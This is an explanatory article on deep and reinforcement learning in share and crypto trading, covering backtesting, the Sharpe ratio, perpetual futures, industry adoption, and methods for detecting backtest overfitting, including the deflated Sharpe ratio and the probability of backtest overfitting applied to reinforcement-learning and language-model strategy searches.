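# Deep and Reinforcement Learning in Financial and Cryptocurrency Trading: Safety, Reliability and Oversight

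## What a learned trading system is and how it is tested

A learned trading system is a program that buys and sells financial assets using rules learned from data. The model may be a neural network that forecasts tomorrow's share price, a program that learned to place orders by practising on past market data, or a language model that reads the news and has access to a trading account. Banks, trading firms, fund managers and private individuals use these systems to trade shares, cryptocurrencies and other assets.

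Algorithmic trading is older than learned trading systems. A program that splits a large order into equal slices over the day follows a schedule somebody chose, and anyone who reads the code can predict what it will do. With a learned system, people choose the data, the training objective and the limits, but nobody can predict the resulting behaviour by reading the code. This makes testing especially important, and it means a bad test can do as much damage as a bad model.

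### One decision, from data to profit

Suppose a fund worth one million dollars holds 100 shares of a company. Buyers bid 49.98 dollars a share and sellers ask 50.02. The fund's trading system takes in market data (prices, volumes, perhaps news) and reduces them to features, which are numbers such as the past week's return. The model turns the features into a forecast, say a rise of 0.4% by tomorrow. A sizing rule turns the forecast into a target position of 400 shares, about 2% of the fund. Since the fund already holds 100, the system sends an order to buy 300. Sellers are offering 200 shares at 50.02 and the next 100 at 50.03, so the fills (the completed trades) cost 15,007 dollars.

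The next day, the midpoint between bid and ask has risen from 50.00 to 50.20 dollars, exactly as the model forecast. The fund sells the 300 shares at the new bid of 50.18 and receives 15,054 dollars. Its profit is 47 dollars, or 41 after a 3-dollar commission on both the purchase and the sale. Without trading costs, a 0.4% rise on 15,000 dollars would have earned 60 dollars. If the model had forecast a rise of 0.1% and been exactly right, the fund would have lost 4 dollars.

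Zhu and Cai (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, a review of the public research up to the end of August 2026, write this chain as an equation:

net return = (holdings after fills × asset returns) − fees − spread − market impact − delay − financing − venue losses

In the example, fees cost 6 dollars and the spread between bid and ask cost 12. Market impact, the change in price caused by one's own order, cost the remaining dollar, but it would probably be the largest cost for a fund a thousand times larger. Financing is the cost of borrowing money or shares, and venue losses occur mostly in crypto. A better model helps only if its advantage remains after every later step, and forecasting accuracy measures only one step.

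### Three designs

The example used a supervised forecaster with a fixed trading rule. Supervised learning means training on past cases with known answers, in this case the features on a given day paired with the return that followed. People write the rule that turns forecasts into positions. Professional traders rely heavily on this approach. *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*, a 2023 study by the Dutch markets regulator (AFM), covered four major firms that trade with their own money. Between 80% and 100% of their algorithms for liquid, standardised instruments used models that continuously predict an instrument's value, and the algorithms changed or cancelled orders based on those predictions.

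A forecaster has a practical advantage in that anyone can check its forecasts the next day, even when nobody can explain them. Its weakness is that it is trained to be accurate, while its owner wants to make money. Zhu and Cai point to work in which models that ignored trading costs favoured short-lived signals that were too expensive to trade on.

Reinforcement learning drops the separate forecast. It uses trial and error to train a policy that maximizes a number called the reward. The policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the system observes directly to a trade. *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making* (Hoque, Ferdaus and Hassan, 2025) traces the idea in finance to Moody and Saffell, who trained a system directly on trading performance in 2001. The approach is attractive because the policy can take costs and existing holdings into account. An expected gain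 of 0.1% may justify keeping a share but not buying it, and a policy can learn that difference. But trial and error with real money is expensive, so nearly all the practice takes place in a simulator. The owner also no longer has a stated forecast to check against the next day's price.

The newest design is the language-model agent, which reads data, reasons in text and can call tools, including one that places orders. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes its working loop. A perception module gathers news, price tables and sometimes charts, and a memory holds past trades and lessons from them. The model reasons about what to do and proposes an action, an execution module converts that into orders within risk limits, and the outcome goes back into memory. Because the model's general abilities come from its training on text, it can trade on a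 central bank statement without anyone having built a feature for it. It also writes a reason for each trade, but even a fluent reason may not be the actual cause of the trade.

Real systems combine these methods. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private body that market firms run to set standards of conduct, describes an illustrative currency dealer. Language models turn news into a sentiment signal, forecasting models predict prices and client interest, and reinforcement learning tunes order execution and client quotes. Fixed limits on price, size and position then apply before anything reaches the market. In this example, the language models are several steps removed from the order because they are too slow to be used any closer to it.

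### Trading as a Markov decision process

To apply reinforcement learning to trading, builders must put the problem in a standard form called a Markov decision process. At each time step, the system observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Markets do not really satisfy this condition, because the system cannot see other traders' plans and positions. Builders add indicators that summarise the past to come closer to it.

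Gort, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading*, give a typical version, for ten coins:

- The state is the cash in the account, the holding of each coin, the price of each coin and six indicators per coin, such as trading volume and measures of momentum. That makes 1 + 10 + 10 + 60 = 81 numbers.
- The action is the change in the holding of each coin. The system may not sell coins it does not own, and it carries out sales before purchases. If the cash runs short, the purchase does not happen.
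- The reward is the change in portfolio value over the step, less a fee of 0.3% of the value traded.

For example, an account that trades one cryptocurrency might hold 5,000 dollars in cash and 50 coins priced at 100 dollars each. In one step, the policy buys 20 more coins.

| | Before the trade | After the trade | One step later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 100 | 100 | 101 |
| Coins | 50 | 70 | 70 |
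| Cash | 5,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Portfolio value | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,070 |

The fee is 0.3% of 2,000, or 6 dollars, so the reward is 10,070 − 10,000 − 6 = 64. The paper's equations subtract the fee from the reward but not from the cash balance, which would be 2,994 dollars in a real account. If the price had fallen to 99 instead, the reward would have been −76.

The account already held 50 coins, so doing nothing would have earned 50, and the purchase added only 14 of the 64. The training algorithm receives the full 64 as the reward, and it needs a great many steps to separate the effect of the system's own actions from that of a rising market.

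What the policy maximises is the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward from the first step, r₁ is the reward from the next, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor no greater than 1. With γ at 0.99, a dollar gained a hundred steps from now counts as about 37 cents.

Hoque and colleagues group training methods into families. Value-based methods estimate how much discounted reward each action will bring and pick the best. Policy-based methods adjust the policy directly to raise the return. Actor-critic methods do both, with one network (the actor) choosing trades and another (the critic) estimating their value. The three most common algorithms in trading papers are actor-critic methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) improves the policy on newly collected experience and limits each update so that the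 new policy stays close to the old one. Soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses stored experience and adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, which keeps the policy trying different actions. Twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3) trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to overestimate the value of actions. It also updates the actor less often than the critics.

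All of these algorithms are sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that the builder fixes before training, such as the size of each learning step. Gort and colleagues stress that the same algorithm on the same data can trade quite differently when the settings change. Builders therefore train many versions and need a way to choose among them.

### Backtests and the Sharpe ratio

The usual test is a backtest, a simulation of how a strategy would have performed on past data. The program starts at a past date, gives the system only the data available then, records the system's order, assumes it was filled, and moves forward one time step.

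Builders normally divide the historical data into three consecutive periods. They fit the model on the training period, then compare configurations on the validation period and keep the best one. The test period should be used only once, at the end. Data used to build or choose the strategy are called in-sample, and data kept apart from both steps are called out-of-sample. Testing should follow the order of time, so a model trained on data from 2023 should not be tested on data from 2022.

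In walk-forward testing, the builder trains on one period and tests on the next, for example training on 2018 to 2021 and testing on 2022, then moves both windows forward a year and repeats. This resembles real use, where a firm retrains as time passes. Gort and colleagues object that a validation period shows only one market situation, and a strategy that simply buys will look good if the market rose throughout a long period. The number of configurations the builder tried before reporting the best one matters at least as much.

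Testing practice is inconsistent in the newest part of the field. Xia and colleagues examined 80 trading agents whose decisions had been tested in a backtest, a simulation or live trading. The studies reported splitting the data chronologically for 50 of the agents and reported transaction costs for 47. Results that leave out costs are hard to take seriously, as the example of the 300 shares showed.

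Trading strategies are commonly compared by their Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. A strategy that earns 0.05% a day above the risk-free rate, with a daily standard deviation of 1%, has a daily ratio of 0.05. To annualize it, analysts multiply by the square root of the number of trading days in a year, assuming that daily returns are independent of one another. The same daily ratio becomes 0.79 for shares, which trade on about 252 days a year, and 0.96 for crypto, which trades on 365. Published ratios differ in this convention and in their assumptions about costs, leverage and benchmarks, so Zhu and Cai declined to pool them.

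### Why market data are hard to learn from

The daily noise in that strategy's returns is twenty times as large as the signal. The strategy needs about 1,600 trading days, or more than six years, for its average return to be two standard errors above zero, the usual rough threshold for believing an effect. A ratio of 0.79 would be respectable. A network with thousands of adjustable weights will find many patterns in six years of prices, most of them due to chance.

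More data help less than one would expect, especially for the events that matter most. Twenty years of daily prices for 3,000 companies make about 15 million observations, but nearly all the companies fall together in a crash, so the number of independent examples of crashes is closer to a handful. Crashes also don't resemble each other much. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) makes the related point that in periods of stress, markets depart from the historical patterns on which firms trained and validated their models.

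A price pattern may also fade once traders find it, because everyone who exploits it moves the price and shrinks the profit. Image classifiers don't have this problem, since training on a photograph doesn't change it. AFM describes an example in which a pension fund buys a large block over several hours. This creates steady demand, and an adaptive algorithm can learn to buy ahead of it. The fund's brokers respond by splitting orders into smaller pieces or moving to less visible venues, and the pattern fades. Zhu and Cai report evidence of the same effect on a larger scale, with hedge funds that advertise AI losing their early lead as the technology spreads.

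None of this makes prediction impossible. Zhu and Cai accept that several methods achieved large out-of-sample results on historical data, but they found no public record of a general AI method that made lasting profits after costs, across different market conditions and at a stated amount of capital. Private records could be better, since a firm with a working strategy has good reason to keep it secret.

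### What is different in crypto

Stock exchanges have set trading hours, but crypto trades through nights and weekends, so a crypto trading system can go wrong at any hour with no market close to interrupt it. This difference is narrowing. *Equities and Options Monthly Metrics February 2026* (2026), from the American securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, notes that the 24X National Exchange was the first to win approval for 23-hour trading in shares.

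A coin trades on many venues at once, at slightly different prices and fees, so a backtest on one venue's prices may not carry over to another. Price histories are also short, because most coins have existed for only a few years. Gort and colleagues trained on data from February to April 2022 and tested on the 58 days that followed. The market crashed twice during the test, which made it severe, but 58 days is a very small sample.

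The biggest difference is that much crypto trading takes place in perpetual futures, which are contracts without an expiry date. Traders hold them on margin, meaning they put down a fraction of the position's value. Buyers and sellers make periodic funding payments to each other, which keep the contract's price near that of the coin itself. At a funding rate of 0.01% every eight hours, the buyer of a 10,000-dollar position pays 3 dollars a day, which is 0.3% of a 1,000-dollar margin.

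Liquidation is worse. The venue closes a position by force when the margin behind it runs too low. Suppose the buyer holds 100 coins at 100 dollars on that 1,000-dollar margin, and the venue requires the remaining margin to be at least 5% of the position's value. A fall of 5.3%, to about 94.7, triggers the closure, and the buyer loses more than half the margin. If the price then climbs to 104 by evening, the leveraged buyer has still lost money despite a correct forecast, while someone who bought the 100 coins outright is 400 dollars ahead. A backtest that uses only daily closing prices would miss the liquidation.

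Trading directly on a blockchain, without a company in the middle, adds further costs. Traders pay a fee for each transaction, sometimes even a failed one, and others can see a pending order and place their own ahead of it. Zhu and Cai therefore assess shares, coins, perpetual futures and on-chain trading separately, and warn that a good backtest in one is not evidence of how a system will perform in another. They also found less research on AI in crypto than in shares.

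### Who uses such systems in 2026

In *Agents of change*, a speech of 30 June, the Bank of England's Sarah Breeden (2026) said that trading firms "mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, such as research", but that this could change quickly. Her source is the FMSB review of February 2026, which is based on discussions with practitioners at member firms. They most often described AI as a component of a larger system, used for example to forecast price or volume or to estimate how easily an order will find a counterparty. FMSB reports no market-facing AI that operates with full autonomy, and its understanding is that generative AI is not being used for direct trading.

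This finding is the industry's own account of itself, and it relies on a strict definition of "full autonomy". By FMSB's standard, a model that sends thousands of orders an hour is not fully autonomous as long as it has fixed external limits and a human trader can step in. The finding concerns the controls around the models and does not mean that a person looks at each trade.

Regulators' figures seem to conflict because each regulator counted something different. *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), from the European Union's markets authority, ESMA, collected 836 uses of AI in a survey in the third quarter of 2025. Only 10 were algorithmic trading and 3 high-frequency trading; another 19 were portfolio optimisation. Respondents classed 5% of all uses as having the human out of the loop. The Dutch finding of 80% to 100% is far higher, but a third of ESMA's respondents had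 ten employees or fewer, and only 8 of the 728 responses came from the Netherlands, where AFM had studied four large specialists. Learned forecasting is close to universal among a few firms that trade enormous volumes, and rare among the many small ones. AFM's 2026 study agrees with FMSB that machine learning is widespread in algorithmic trading but fully autonomous trading by AI agents is not.

Fund managers are even more cautious. The consultancy Mercer surveyed 131 of them in early 2026, and its *Moving Beyond the AI Pitch* reports that 55% used AI in at least one investment process, mostly for research and generating signals. Only 6% used it for decision-making, and only 8% reported better returns from it.

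The most recent reports also suggest that agents have limited autonomy at trading firms. On 27 November, *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) described a survey in which nearly half of the capital-markets firms had generative AI in production. A week earlier, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported that traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them employed for a while, though traders have an interest in that outcome. In July, *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) reported that major American banks were giving agents roles in trading, treasury and wealth management. The reports are compatible, since a role in trading may not include authority to place orders, but agents are gaining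 authority. They have gained the most outside these firms, among private individuals who let an agent run their own accounts.

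## Choosing the best of many backtests

Builders of learned trading systems usually keep the best of many backtested versions, and they have no obvious alternative. But the chosen version's results partly reflect luck, and with market data luck can easily account for all of them. Backtest overfitting is the mistake of choosing a strategy because it fits accidents of past data, so that its measured performance does not recur.

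### A profitable rule in random prices

Testing enough trading rules can produce a good backtest even on random prices. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) generated 1,000 days of random prices, about four years' worth, which no rule could have predicted. They then searched for the best monthly trading rule among 8,800 combinations of the business day to enter, the number of days to hold, the loss at which to exit, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.27 and was significant at the 1% level on a standard test.

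The test would have been fine for one rule picked in advance, since a rule without skill does that well less than once in a hundred attempts. But the researchers made 8,800 attempts and looked only at the best result.

How good should a worthless winner look? Suppose a builder tries N strategies without any skill over a backtest of y years. Each measured annual Sharpe ratio is then a random number centred on zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√y. Bailey and colleagues approximate the expected value of the highest one as

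E[best] ≈ (1/√y) × [(1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))]

Z⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Z⁻¹(0.98) is 2.05. Here γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577, not the discount factor from reinforcement learning, and e is about 2.718.

The best of 50 worthless strategies tested over 87 days of crypto trading should show an annual Sharpe ratio of about 4.7. The first term is the standard normal quantile at 1 − 1/50 = 0.98, which is 2.05, and the second is the quantile at 1 − 1/(50e) = 0.9926, which is 2.44. Weighted by 0.423 and 0.577, they add up to 2.28. Since 87 days are 0.238 of a year, dividing by √0.238, or 0.488, gives the annual ratio. For 45 trials over five years, the weighted sum is 2.24, and dividing by √5 gives an annual Sharpe ratio of almost exactly 1.

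| Independent trials without skill | Expected best Sharpe ratio, 87 days | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

*Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) puts the highest true Sharpe ratio to expect of a real strategy at around 0.16 a day, or 2.5 a year. With 87 days of data, the best backtest among ten worthless strategies should exceed that by luck. This effect shrinks with the square root of the history's length, so halving it takes a history four times as long.

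The formula assumes that all the true Sharpe ratios are zero, the trials are independent, N is fairly large, and the measured ratios follow a normal curve with the same spread. The normal curve is a reasonable approximation for long records but a poorer one for short records that include a crash. Zero is also the wrong baseline for strategies that mostly hold coins in a rising market, because they all make money without skill.

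Independence between trials is the assumption that fails most often. A 51-day moving average, for example, is nearly the same strategy as a 50-day one. If the 8,800 trials in the random-price experiment had been independent, the best ratio should have been about 1.9. It was 1.27, which is closer to what a hundred independent trials would give, although one experiment is only a rough guide. Using the raw number of trials in the formula therefore overstates the role of luck in a search through similar strategies.

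How the selected strategy performs later depends on the market. In simulations where past returns had no effect on later ones, Bailey and colleagues found that selected strategies with in-sample ratios between 1.2 and 2.6 later earned nothing on average. When they made performance tend to return to a long-run level, the selected strategies lost money, because the run of luck that got them chosen then reversed. They conclude that a good overfitted backtest predicts bad results, but this is too strong as a general rule because it depends on how much returns reverse in a given market. It is better to expect a return of zero before costs, and therefore a loss after them.

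### How reinforcement learning multiplies the trials

Reinforcement learning models have unusually many settings to choose. In their crypto experiment, Gort and colleagues varied six hyperparameters, including the learning rate, the discount factor and the width of the network. With three to five values for each, one algorithm has 2,700 possible configurations. The researchers tried 50 of them per agent, because 50 random draws have about a 92% chance of hitting the best 5% of the grid at least once. That is a sensible reason to search, but each additional draw also makes it more likely that some configuration will do well in the backtest by luck.

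Training with several random seeds adds more trials if the builder keeps only the best result. The seed determines the network's starting weights and the random actions the policy tries while learning, so two runs with otherwise identical settings can produce quite different policies. Averaging the results over several seeds reduces this noise.

Researchers also choose the reward function. One version may reward the policy for the change in portfolio value, another may subtract a penalty for volatility, and a third may penalise falls from the previous peak. Fifty settings, five seeds and four reward functions make 1,000 trials. If the trials were independent, the expected best Sharpe ratio over 87 days would rise from 4.7 for 50 trials to 6.7 for 1,000. They would not be independent, so the real increase would be smaller, but reporting only "50 configurations" would leave out most of the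 search.

Software can now do the choosing as well. Gort and colleagues describe FinRL-Podracer, a cloud system that trains agents with different hyperparameters, ranks them by return and keeps the top one. Language-model agents can run a similar search by proposing strategies and using the backtest results to propose new ones. Gencay (2026) points out in *What survives honest evaluation?* that such an agent can run dozens of backtests before its operator sees any results.

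### The deflated Sharpe ratio

If luck raises the best result by a predictable amount, one can raise the bar by the same amount. This is the idea of the deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, introduced. The calculation has two steps. First comes the threshold, which is the best ratio one would expect from the search if no strategy had skill:

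SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))]

Then comes the distance between the winner and the threshold, measured in standard errors and converted into a number between 0 and 1:

DSR = Z( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃·SR + ((γ₄ − 1)/4)·SR²) )

SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period (per day, for daily data), T is the number of periods and V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials. Z is the cumulative normal curve. γ₃ is the skewness of the returns (how lopsided they are) and γ₄ is their kurtosis (how often extreme returns occur). Strategies that earn a little on most days and occasionally lose a lot have negative skewness, which increases their standard error in the formula. Users normally require a DSR of at least 0.95.

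In Gencay's experiment, an agent based on GPT-4.1, a language model from 2025, proposed 100 strategies for trading large American shares. The software logged every backtest on data from 2017 to 2021, for a total of 102 trials. The best strategy had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the shares. The threshold for 102 trials was 1.21. Over five years the standard error of an annual ratio is about 1/√5, or 0.45, so the best strategy was 0.48/0.45 = 1.07 standard errors above the threshold. That gives a DSR of 0.86, which was too low for the strategy to pass.

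The result is very sensitive to N. The agent's proposals used only 22 distinct combinations of features, with different parameters and wiring. Counting 22 independent trials instead of 102, with V unchanged, would lower the threshold to about 0.93 and raise the DSR to just above 0.95, so the same backtest would pass. Neither count is clearly right, since two strategies with the same features can trade differently.

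Statisticians try to settle this by estimating an effective number of trials from the correlations between the strategies' returns. A hundred strategies that follow the same three market factors count as far fewer than a hundred trials. The effective number is hard to estimate when there are more strategies than days of data, because the correlations become unreliable. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) uses a method that adjusts noisy correlations towards more conservative values, and in simulations the method recovered the number of independent strategies almost exactly. However, independent strategies are the easy case, and a real search rarely produces them.

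A full count of trials can also make a test impossible to pass. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) recorded every trial, and the count had reached 545 by the time it evaluated its pre-registered strategies on 139 test days. The threshold for one strategy was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or more than 4 a year. No strategy came near it, and none plausibly could have if 0.16 a day is about the most one can expect. The paper used the theoretical sampling variance for V because many of its trials had produced accuracy scores instead of Sharpe ratios. Failing under these conditions is weak evidence against a strategy and mostly shows that 139 days are too few after a search of that size.

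*Machine Learning Enhanced Multi-Factor Quantitative Trading* (2025) reports a Sharpe ratio of 1.63 over three years of trading Chinese shares, using a neural network chosen from about 50 configurations. It also reports a threshold of 0.93 and a deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) of 0.978, but this DSR doesn't follow from the other figures. The Sharpe ratio exceeds the threshold by 0.70, which over three years is 1.21 standard errors, or 1.18 with the paper's skewness and kurtosis. That gives a DSR of about 0.88, so the strategy fails the usual test on the paper's own figures.

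The same paper wrongly describes its DSR as the probability that the true Sharpe ratio is above zero. A DSR of 0.95 means that a strategy whose true ratio equalled the threshold would do this well only 5% of the time. The probability that the strategy is good also depends on how many good strategies there were to find. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists this confusion among five frequent errors, along with the failure to adjust for multiple tests.

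The deflated ratio's greatest weakness is that an outsider cannot calculate it. An investor can compute T, the skewness and the kurtosis from the returns, but only the builder knows how many strategies were discarded and how widely their results varied. According to Bailey and colleagues, published backtests almost never state the number of trials.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

Another approach is to repeat the comparison on different parts of the data and check whether the same strategies keep winning. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) introduced a procedure for this, combinatorially symmetric cross-validation, in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*. It requires the returns of every strategy the builder tried, but no information about how the strategies work.

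1. Put the profits and losses into a matrix with one row per period and one column per trial.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, in order of time.
3. Choose half the blocks as in-sample data and use the other half as out-of-sample data. Do this in every possible way.
4. For each split, find the strategy with the best in-sample performance.
5. Rank that winner among all N strategies on the out-of-sample half, with 1 as the worst, and divide the rank by N + 1. Call the result ω.
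6. Convert ω into a logit, λ = ln(ω/(1 − ω)), which is negative when the winner falls below the median.
7. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the share of splits with a logit of zero or less.

Suppose a builder has tried four strategies and split their history into four blocks, A to D. The table shows each strategy's profit in each block, in thousands of dollars. Performance here means total profit, though the Sharpe ratio is a more common measure.

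| Strategy | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | −5 | −4 | 2 |
| 2 | −4 | −2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | −4 | −1 | −5 |

Four blocks can be split into two in-sample and two out-of-sample blocks in six ways. When A and B are in-sample, Strategy 1 has the best result, a gain of 11. On C and D it loses 9, the worst result of the four strategies, so its rank is 1, ω is 1/5 and the logit is ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39.

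| In-sample | Winner | Out-of-sample | Winner's rank (4 is best) | ω | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | C, D | 1 | 0.2 | −1.39 |
| A, C | 1 | B, D | 1 | 0.2 | −1.39 |
| A, D | 1 | B, C | 2 | 0.4 | −0.41 |
| B, C | 3 | A, D | 3 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| B, D | 3 | A, C | 3 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| C, D | 2 | A, B | 1 | 0.2 | −1.39 |

Four of the six logits are negative, so the PBO is 67%. Yet Strategy 3 never had a losing block, and a builder who used all the data would have picked it. The PBO describes the selection method, not the strategy, and here it means that choosing the top performer on half of this history is a poor way to find one that does well on the other half.

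A real calculation uses more blocks. The authors recommend 16, which allow 12,870 splits. If selection is no better than picking at random, the PBO should be around 50%, and they obtained 55% for their best rule on random prices. When they added a genuine monthly pattern to the prices, the PBO fell to 13%. They also suggest rejecting strategies with a PBO above 5%, which would have meant rejecting the genuine pattern.

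The paper's simulations show how hard it can be to find a good strategy among bad ones. Each simulation mixed one good strategy with 99 that had a Sharpe ratio of zero. When the good strategy had a ratio of 1, the PBO was between 70% and 80% over 1,000 days and between 40% and 50% over 2,000 days. When it had a ratio of 2, the PBO was between 10% and 20% over 1,000 days and at most 4% over 2,000 days.

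Builders often prefer a simpler safeguard, which is to hold back a test period until the end. Bailey and colleagues object that researchers already know how markets behaved in that period, that a short period proves little, and that the method ignores the number of trials. The last objection is weak if the period really went unused until the end, because only the winning strategy is then tested on it, and only once. But an outsider can seldom verify that, and a builder who dislikes the result is tempted to go back and change something.

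Leaving out failed trials distorts the PBO, and so does adding hopeless ones, since they make the winner's rank look better. If all the strategies are about equally good, the PBO will be high even though any of them would be a reasonable choice. For a guided search, where each attempt builds on earlier ones, the authors recommend including only the final result of each search in the matrix. They also warn against using PBO to guide the search, because the search will then overfit to the PBO.

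### Five agents in the crypto crash of 2022

Gort and colleagues applied this test to reinforcement learning. Their 2022 experiment used five-minute prices for ten heavily traded coins: Bitcoin, Ether, Solana, Litecoin, Avalanche, Polygon's MATIC, Chainlink, NEAR, Uniswap and Aave. The training period ran from 2 February to 30 April 2022, and the test period from 1 May to 27 June.

For their own method, combinatorial cross-validation, they divided the 87 training days into five groups. Each pair of groups served once as the validation set while the agent trained on the other three, which made ten splits. The purpose is to judge each configuration in several market situations instead of one. They ran 50 hyperparameter trials for each of three algorithms (PPO, TD3 and SAC), averaged each trial's performance over the splits and kept the best configuration. For comparison, they also selected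 PPO agents with an ordinary walk-forward split and with five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the validation set.

They then estimated the PBO for each of the five agents from its 50 trials, using 14 blocks, and rejected any agent whose PBO was 10% or more. Their benchmarks were a portfolio that started with equal amounts of the ten coins and a broad S&P crypto index.

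| Agent or benchmark | Probability of overfitting | Verdict at 10% | Return in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, combinatorial | 8.0% | passed | −34.96% |
| Equal weights | – | – | −47.78% |
| PPO, walk-forward | 17.5% | rejected | −49.39% |
| S&P index | – | – | −50.78% |
| PPO, five-fold | 7.9% | passed | −55.54% |
| TD3, combinatorial | 9.6% | passed | −59.08% |
| SAC, combinatorial | 21.3% | rejected | −59.48% |

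The authors emphasise the top row, where the PPO agent they selected lost 34.96%, far less than either benchmark. They conclude that less overfitted agents earn higher returns, but the other rows don't support this well. Two more agents passed the test, and both lost more than equal weights did. The walk-forward agent, which the test rejected, did better than both. The agent with the lowest probability of overfitting came third of five. With so few agents and one test period, the table can't show whether the probability of overfitting predicts returns.

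The winning PPO agent may have lost less simply because it held more cash while the market fell by half. Its returns were about half as volatile as those of the equal-weight portfolio. An investor who put half the money into the ten coins on the first day and kept the rest in cash would have had similar volatility and lost about 24%.

The design also gave the agents an advantage they could not have had in real trading. Whenever an index of crypto volatility rose above a threshold, they sold everything and stopped buying. Gort and colleagues set the threshold at 90.1, the index's average during two crashes, from 6 to 12 May and from 9 to 15 June 2022. Both crashes are in the test period, so nobody could have known that number when the test began on 1 May. The equal-weight portfolio had no such rule and still beat four of the five agents.

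The simulation also assumed that every order was filled at the market price, without slippage (the difference between the expected and actual prices). The authors argue that these coins are liquid. That is plausible for a small account in normal times, but the assumption is least safe when a trader sells everything during a crash.

The 10% threshold is a limit on the share of splits in which the in-sample winner drops below the median. The paper describes it as a significance level. In an ordinary test, a 10% significance level means that the test raises a false alarm in 10% of the cases where nothing is wrong, a rate statisticians derive from how the test statistic varies by chance. Nothing in the paper's calculation establishes how often a sound agent would exceed the limit, or how often an overfitted one would stay under it. Fourteen blocks allow 3,432 splits, but all of them reuse the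 same 87 days. All five agents would have failed at the 5% cut-off that Bailey and colleagues suggest.

The way the paper builds the matrix may also bias its results. Each column averages a trial's returns over validation sets from different dates, so the same stretch of the market can contribute to both halves of a split. In-sample and out-of-sample ranks would then agree more often than they should, and the estimated probabilities of overfitting would be too low.

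Later evidence supports combinatorial cross-validation more strongly than the 2022 experiment did. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) cites a 2024 comparison on synthetic data by Arian, Norouzi Mobarekeh and Seco, in which a purged version of the method did best at limiting overfitting. Purging removes training observations that overlap in time with the validation data. Walk-forward testing is still the industry standard.

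### When a language model runs the search

Much of the newest work on overfitting tests concerns language models that search for strategies. Gencay's study is the most thorough example because it recorded all the trials and then tested the winning strategies on data from later years.

The strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 and a DSR of 0.86 did collapse. From 2022 to 2025 its Sharpe ratio was 0.18 and it earned 4.7% in total, while holding all the shares earned 40.8%. The strategy had narrowly failed the DSR test, and that result proved correct. The PBO of 1% was badly misleading because it depends on how the winner ranks against the agent's other candidates. Most of those lost money, so the winner stayed near the top even after its own profits had almost vanished.

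The PBO did better in a second experiment. Gencay gave the agent 39 exchange-traded funds covering shares, bonds, commodities and currencies, with data from 2007 to 2016. The best strategy it found had a modest ratio of 0.37, and the PBO for the search was 80%. Over the following nine years the strategy lost 21%, while a strategy with random weights made 23%, so out-of-sample profit alone is weak evidence that a strategy is good.

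Using a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, did not change the outcome. The search on American shares covered more varied ideas, but its best strategy's ratio fell from 0.44 to −0.33. Models have improved since, and a better one may find better strategies, but it can also run far more backtests. Gencay calculates that the threshold for 10,000 candidates would be about 1.5 times the threshold for 100, if their results were equally dispersed.

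The hardest results to judge came from five shorter searches of 18 trials each. All five arrived at the same family of strategies, which trade on volatility breakouts, and all five made between 26% and 33% in the later period. None came close to passing the deflated test, with scores between 0.15 and 0.29, and holding the shares earned more. The agent may have found something real, but four years are too short to tell. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of out-of-sample data to reach two standard errors above zero, even before any correction for the search. A firm that uses strict tests therefore has to accept that they will reject many modest strategies that work.

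*MadEvolve* (2026) draws a more optimistic conclusion about automated search. Its language model repeatedly rewrote a trading program, and the authors kept the best of 335 versions. That version made 1.85 million dollars in simulated profit on the validation data and 724,000 on held-out data. Both figures are far above what the authors calculate the best of 335 would have made if each version had only repeated the original program's performance with random noise. This is good evidence that the rewriting had a real effect in the simulation, but weaker evidence of a profitable strategy, because the results of a version that takes larger risks will also vary more than the original program's did. The authors note that both periods used the same backtest logic, so a flaw in the simulator could have raised both figures.

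Adaptive searches also make the calculation harder, because N is no longer fixed in advance. Two papers from November 2026 address this problem. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) covers deflation inside the search loop and the ways a search can exploit it. *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (2026) covers anytime-valid tests, whose error rate holds however often someone checks the results and decides whether to continue.

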